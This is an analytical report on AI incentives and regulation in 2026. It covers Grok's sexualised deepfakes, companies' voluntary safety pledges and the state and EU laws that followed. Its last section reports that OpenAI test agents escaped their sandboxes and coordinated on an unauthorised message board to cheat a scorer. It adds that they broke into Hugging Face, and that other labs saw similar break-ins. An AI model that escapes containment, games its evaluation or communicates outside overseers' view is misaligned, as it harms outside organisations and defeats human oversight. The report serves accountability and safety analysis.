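The company's main argument is that "bad actors" misused a legitimate tool. It says it tightened protections promptly, acts against the accounts involved and reports them to the police. In July 2026 it also sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children that he had made with Grok (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

Punishing these users seems fair, since they chose to make the images. Grok also had to generate each one. Unlike a camera maker, which can't see what its customers photograph, xAI had software that processed every request before carrying it out. The later limits show that xAI could block at least some of these requests.

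Musk also accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. A block on revealing clothes catches some legitimate images, such as satire and people's edits of their own photos. AI Forensics, a research group that studied Grok's images from the last week of December, identified more than 350 public figures in them, about a third of whom were politicians. The censorship objection is much weaker for images of private individuals, and it doesn't apply to images of children.

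The company makes a different argument against Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing over sexualised images of her. It says obviously fictitious AI material can't breach a person's right to privacy. The argument isn't absurd, because a fake picture reveals nothing true about someone's body, but a picture can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it is real.

### What each authority did

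| Authority | Main powers | Action in 2026 | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocking access | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | Restored access by early February |
| Ofcom, UK | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; court orders to block a site | Opened an investigation on 12 January | No provisional decision as of October |
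| California | Orders to stop and lawsuits under state law | Opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI to stop two days later | No lawsuit reported |
| European Commission | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue; interim orders | Opened an investigation in late January | Undecided |
| Baltimore | Civil penalties under the city's consumer law | Sued in March | No ruling reported |
| Virginia and Oregon | Penalties under state consumer law | Sued on 23 November | Just begun |

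Indonesia and Malaysia acted first because they could block Grok without having to prove that xAI had broken a detailed set of duties. A block also shuts out people who use the chatbot lawfully, but the company loses users immediately and can end the block by fixing the fault. Both countries restored access after xAI promised safeguards.

X announced its wider limit three days after Malaysia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The timing suggests that regulators' threats mattered, but the press and the public were also angry, so we can't credit regulators with all of the change.

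*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) describes the British procedure. Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision if it thinks the company broke the law, hears the company's reply and then makes a final decision. One of X's duties is to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. The law therefore already required X to assess the risks of a tool like this before releasing it, but not to get permission for the release. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had complied.

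The investigation has nevertheless changed X and Grok. Ofcom found that X was showing age-restricted pornography to some accounts that hadn't verified their users' ages, and X fixed this. Ofcom also said it couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots, but it persuaded the company to stop British users from making or viewing pornography with the app's image tool. The government also brought forward a law against creating such images, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*.

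The European Commission is examining whether the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, required X to send it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the network (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission had already ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the act against images of child abuse, which are plainly illegal, it will struggle with more disputed harms such as disinformation.

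In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with paid blue checkmarks, for gaps in its advertising records and for restricting researchers' access to data. X is challenging the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Fines are less likely to deter a company if its own government helps to fight them.

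In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January, demanding that it remove the existing images, act against the users who had made illegal ones and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. The Pennsylvania Attorney General called the misuse "all too predictable" and said the company should have dealt with it before release. No state sued until November.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and for any profits from the violations. It mainly claims that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, so the court might not count each image as a violation. If it does, the penalty for 80,000 images would be $200 million.

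### Penalties compared with the money raised

On 6 January, six days after Musk's bikini post, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, reportedly at a valuation of about $230 billion. The same day, X's head of product wrote that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Britain's technology minister also demanded urgent action from X that day (Associated Press, 2026). In early February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, valuing it at $250 billion. SpaceX has since renamed the business SpaceX Super Intelligence.

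There is no sign that the scandal made it hard for xAI to raise money, but these numbers don't prove that investors approved of the images or didn't care. The investors in the January round had probably agreed terms before the surge. Musk controlled both companies in the February deal, so the price wasn't an independent judgement by the market.

The fines look small beside these sums. The €120 million fine, which was for other offences, is about 0.7% of what xAI raised in January. If X's revenue is $3 billion a year, Ofcom's largest possible fine would be $300 million, or 1.5% of what xAI raised that month, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

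But whether a fine is large enough depends on how much the company gained by launching without proper limits, which nobody outside the company knows. The gain might be a few weeks of extra subscriptions, which a fine of this size would easily cancel. It could be much larger if Musk's companies wanted attention and users for a chatbot that was behind its rivals. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors think Musk may also have encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, but they haven't proved it.

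### Why rivals' restraint didn't help

In a lawsuit, Virginia alleges that most major AI developers had designed their products so that people couldn't make sexualised images with them. xAI's own marketing partly supports this claim, because the company promoted Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject.

If most rivals did block these images from the start, competition didn't force every company to drop its standards. A company that sells AI to businesses and schools would probably lose more business from a reputation for undressing people than it would gain from the extra users. Grok was behind, so it had more to gain from being different. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is behind also has more reason to take risks.

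But the rivals' restraint didn't protect women whose photographs were on X. Even if nine out of ten chatbots refuse to undress people, someone who wants such a picture can use the tenth. Car safety is different, because most pedestrians are safer if nine out of ten carmakers fit better brakes. Like the pedestrians in the driverless-car cases, the person in the photograph isn't a customer. Protecting her requires a rule that binds every company offering such a tool.

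### The European ban

The European Union adopted such a rule after the Grok scandal, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers both tools made for this purpose and general tools sold without reasonable safety measures. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

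The ban fills two of the gaps that slowed the Grok cases. Officials can act when safeguards are missing, without first showing how far the images spread. Because the ban applies to the AI system and not only to a social network, it should also cover Grok's app and website. It works much like the minimum standard in Qi's model, since a company can't lawfully get ahead by launching without safeguards. But nobody has to check a tool before its release, so enforcement still depends on officials noticing a breach.

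So far, regulators aren't well prepared to enforce the EU's ban on sexualised deepfakes. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still available, according to research cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

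Heavy fines may work on a company the size of xAI, but a small undressing site may have little money and no office in Europe. Such sites still need app stores, search engines and advertising to reach customers. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps. The Commission hasn't yet accused any of them of breaking the law.

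## Voluntary safety promises and the laws that followed

Europe's ban on undressing tools came eleven months after pictures made by Grok spread across X. By then the largest AI companies had been promising for more than three years to deal with much bigger dangers on their own. These promises are a fair test of whether well-organised firms regulate themselves, because the companies made them voluntarily.

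### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test new systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. They also agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nine more companies signed within about a year. The commitments mostly covered models more powerful than any then available, and carried no penalty for breaking them.

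Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on what dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework had to describe the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If the company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

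On the optimistic view, a careful firm would behave almost exactly this way. But each company would set the level itself and decide whether a model had reached it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It finds that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI are still voluntary, although a few governments have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

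### How well they kept the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the disclosures of all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

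The study gave credit only for what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. It may also have good reasons not to publish security details that could help attackers. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, breaking it won't do much damage to the company's reputation.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of the promises in 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a lot by borrowing from each other. The frameworks were particularly weak on the hardest part of the Seoul promise. Companies generally hadn't put a number on the risk they would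 tolerate, or said what capability would make them pause development.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes a safety index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their practices as well as their policies. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping very capable AI under control. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and a different panel might give different grades, but the ranking is similar to the other studies' rankings.

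It is easier to check whether companies published their safety reports on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. It said the early release was experimental, a label its managers had also hoped would lead people to forgive Bard's flaws. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI said the model wasn't at the frontier and didn't need one, which may be right under the wording of the White House commitments. xAI took six weeks to publish its report on Grok 4. It also had only a draft safety framework ready by the Paris deadline, and it finished the final version in six months rather than the three it had promised.

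None of these delays is known to have hurt anyone. But companies still put the release ahead of reporting on tests they had already run, which was one of their easiest promises to keep.

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very intelligent systems. The following May, just after OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that much, according to people familiar with its work.

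There is also evidence that the frameworks changed what companies did. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as its framework required. Anthropic could add the safeguards and still launch the model, but a promise is harder to keep when it requires a company to delay a launch.

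### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made such a promise in September 2023, months before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to need stronger safeguards than it had, and to resume only once those safeguards were in place. Anyone at the company who wanted a more powerful model therefore had a reason to want the safety work finished. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and then compete to solve the safety problems.

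The pledge always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building dangerous AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection. In May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

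On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company could hardly achieve the strictest security measures alone.

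Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, thought the change was understandable but a bad sign, because methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

A less sympathetic critic would point out that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Anthropic gave up little by making the pledge while its models were too weak to trigger it, and withdrew the pledge as they became stronger. People who had trusted the company more because of the pledge had no say in the withdrawal and could not enforce the pledge. On the other hand, Anthropic announced the change openly, and outsiders may learn more from the new reports than they did from the pledge. Anthropic also paused some of its training in August 2026, although it had no written duty to.

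### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

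These conditions are better than nothing, particularly the public announcement. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it would have to decide quickly while losing customers.

A company with no close rival hardly needs a promise to make it wait, so the promise matters most when a rival is about to release a model or just has. At that point, OpenAI's clause allows it to do less, and Anthropic no longer expects to delay if it lacks a clear lead.

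A conditional promise can still work if everyone makes it. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example, based on Choi and colleagues' model, each promise to test unless the other rushes. A firm would earn $167 million by rushing alone. But if the other firm can respond immediately by rushing too, the firm that broke its promise earns only $134 million, less than the $149 million it would have earned if both had tested.

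If two firms each promise to hold back only while their competitors do, each must be able to see what the other is doing in time to respond. Every serious competitor must also join, since a third firm that has promised nothing can release early and free the other two from their promises. In September 2026, three state legislators who wrote AI safety laws asked for an arrangement of this kind, in which the leading developers would negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development and let independent outsiders verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

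Without such an agreement, Kaplan's defence has some merit. Imagine that two firms share a market equally, that the careful firm's product has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster if everyone uses it, and that the careless firm's has a 10% chance. If expected harm is proportional to the number of users, the two products together have an expected harm of $600 million. If the careful firm withdraws and all its customers switch to the careless firm, the careful firm loses its profits and the expected harm rises to $1 billion.

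This result depends on the careful firm really being much more careful than the other. Every developer can believe it is the more careful one, but they can't all be right. The example also ignores the pressure the careful firm puts on the other firm by continuing to compete.

OpenAI's clause relies on the related argument that a second dangerous system adds little risk once the first is available. This is plausible for deliberate misuse, where one permissive model is enough, as with Grok's pictures. The argument is weak for accidents, because a model that misbehaves on its own does additional damage no matter how badly other companies' models behave.

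### Which promises became law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Only the largest AI projects use that much. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a safety report by the time they deploy each new frontier model, so a company covered by the law can no longer publish the report six weeks late. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can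 seek up to $1 million per violation.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment with many contributors, explains the reasoning. Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. California therefore lets the companies, which know most about the technology, design their own precautions, and gives officials some means of checking them. (Two of the contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

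The weakness is that the company writes the rules it has to follow. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune. A company can also change its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer is therefore more likely to get into trouble for breaking a precise promise than a vague one.

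The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

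In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which KTVU reports is the first state law to require outside safety auditors. Outside audits address part of the problem with companies judging their own safety.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

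The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The American laws have no equivalent. But even in Europe, a developer doesn't need a licence before releasing a model.

The size of the fines also differs enormously. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and it has grown since. A company with exactly that revenue would earn the price of one maximum fine in the following time:

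| Law | Largest fine | Time to earn it | Can officials take a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeated violation | 79 minutes | No |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days | Yes |

In the first example of a release decision, the company expected to earn $300 million by deploying early. A $1 million fine under SB 53 wouldn't change that decision, even if it were certain. The law can still work through publicity, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would interest customers, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers. The European fine could reach $600 million for this company, which would be enough to stop the release if the company put its chance of having to pay above 50%.

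Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough. His company supported all three state laws, but in June 2026 he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to block a release. Under his proposal, independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

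Although Amodei's proposal came four months after Anthropic gave up its own pledge, it is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave, since a rule for everyone removes the fear of falling behind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* points out that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and would renew accusations of self-interest. Amodei wants the testing to resemble the FAA's certification of aircraft, but the 737 MAX crashes suggest that the choice of testers matters as much as the requirement to test.

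### The first attempts at enforcement

The first serious test of the state laws came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the threshold for reporting an incident is also high.

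A law that relies on early warnings should probably cover an incident like this, in which a system escaped its developer's control and did limited damage. OpenAI seems to agree. It had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other companies' systems. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a "surprising 180". In September Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including outside evaluators, independent checks on safety frameworks, a way to shut models down in an emergency and wider incident reporting. Some of these resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed.

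The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to assign each new model one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to its next three major releases, including its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

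OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. If the accusation is right, OpenAI broke a rule it had written for itself weeks before the first of these releases. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

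California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but under older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In a statement quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

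Part of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances about safety, which Bonta calls deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court agrees, a company can face legal risk for breaking a safety promise that no law required it to make. That would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

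The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

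Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, which would add up to little unless the court counts a great many violations. He is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those measures could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53, and could also restrict what it does next, which SB 53 can't do.

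In late August 2026, within a month of getting its powers, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use, while a second set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can test a model itself.

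By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary explanations inadequate. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because the models were still in testing and not on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official conceded that the rules don't cover the testing itself, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Courts may have to settle this. If the lawyers are right, the strongest of these laws doesn't cover some of the most dangerous systems, those still being tested inside the companies that build them.

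Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she also warned that competition could lead companies to release products they hadn't tested enough. She has the legal power to act, but by early December 2026 no fine or forced withdrawal under the AI Act's rules for these models appears to have followed, nor any penalty under SB 53.

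### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

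The last two layers improve on the 2023 commitments. Outside experts had tested particular models before, but a regular auditor who reports to the board could find out whether a company follows its own procedures. Board members could also be personally embarrassed if they ignored a written warning. However, Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a single auditor for all companies or require a particular method of testing. Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client.

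No law requires the companies to do any of this, and the accord has no penalties. The companies promise to fix problems, but not to hold back a model until they have fixed them, so on this point the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

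On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have its internal team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January as well to review compliance.

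## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations during tests. An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands on a computer until it finishes or its budget runs out. Later that year, these four companies and two others signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to make sure that models don't break into other systems.

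These break-ins happened during tests that the agents' developers had set or arranged, not during work for customers, so customers couldn't have prevented them by switching to a safer product.

### Why a check at the point of sale comes too late

Most of the incentives described so far take effect once a company sells a product. But a company may train and test a model for months before that, and its own staff may already be using the model for their work, a practice called internal deployment. Outsiders can see very little of this.

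A test isn't strictly deployment, because nobody is relying on the agent for real work. But an agent that can reach the internet can do the same damage to a stranger's systems whether it is taking a test, being trained or writing software for an employee.

Requiring approval only before sale would not have prevented these break-ins. Licensing a vaccine protects patients, but laboratories need separate safety rules to stop a virus escaping while the vaccine is being developed. The break-ins also happened during tests of how dangerous the models were, so a law that only required more testing before release would have required more of the kind of testing that went wrong.

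Uber's crash in Tempe is the most similar earlier case, because it also happened during testing and harmed an outsider. But Uber tested its cars on public roads, where anyone could see them and the governor could order them off, while OpenAI ran its agents on its own computers.

Officials are also used to thinking about releases. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model behind the July attack, but OpenAI never released that model.

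### The break-in at Hugging Face

In its August 2026 technical report on the attack, OpenAI explains that it was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must find and exploit software weaknesses. It wanted to know the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold with its safeguards on.

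Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and the other agents. The agents could install software only through a server inside OpenAI. The safety of the test depended on that server being secure, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in it.

From 8 July the agents were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another. They worked out that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. They took four private collections of code and some other internal data. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be related to the tests. The harm was small for an attack that gave the agents administrator-level control of some of the company's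 computers.

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got an answer by cheating, but thought OpenAI's automatic scorer would reject it unless they had found it the proper way. The scorer didn't check how answers were found, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

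Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity on their own network. They found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled these credentials, which its attacker had used. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

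In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days and public for three. The announcement also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet when they weren't allowed to. Agents in training also used other people's credentials on Hugging Face that month, though OpenAI thinks this was unrelated to the attack.

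On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the internal server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day.

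OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash didn't understand how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

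OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. So it was monitoring the agents it sold more carefully than the more dangerous ones it was testing, as we should expect if much of the pressure to be careful comes from customers. OpenAI had a reason to turn some safeguards off, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But they could still measure this with a monitor that shuts down a run when an agent leaves its sandbox.

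I think the restart on 7 July was premature by the standard used for releases. Waiting a few weeks would have delayed some measurements of a model that wasn't going on sale, and people inside OpenAI already had evidence that the sandboxes leaked. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What outsiders could investigate

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed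 to be trying to deceive people.

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood, spent only six days investigating at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they produced 91 pages, compared with 37 from OpenAI.

OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes almost entirely from the company. OpenAI probably didn't invent that account, because it is embarrassing. OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards, the full extent of the damage and its own response, which are the parts we most need to judge its incentives.

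In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation*, one reader objected that OpenAI could cut off the investigators' future access if it disliked what they wrote. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's. The comparison is good because the NTSB didn't need Uber's permission to ask why the company had no safety division. METR has also asked for more than it got here. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

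### How long disclosure took

The other companies made their announcements over the next two months. Most of the disclosure dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which doesn't include when Anthropic, Meta or Google first knew of the incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the public | Time from event to disclosure | What prompted disclosure |
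|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days | The victim's announcement and OpenAI's own alert |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Not given | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest | Its own review |
| Meta, one company | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Unknown | Not given |
| Google, three companies | May | Not given | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks | A question from the Wall Street Journal |
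| OpenAI, escape during training | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | 5 days at most | Its own monitoring |

OpenAI went public in July, a day after it knew, which makes it look fastest. But it had little choice, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server and might well have identified the company themselves. The team at OpenAI had first seen agents on the internet in late May, eight weeks before the company told anyone outside that its sandboxes leaked.

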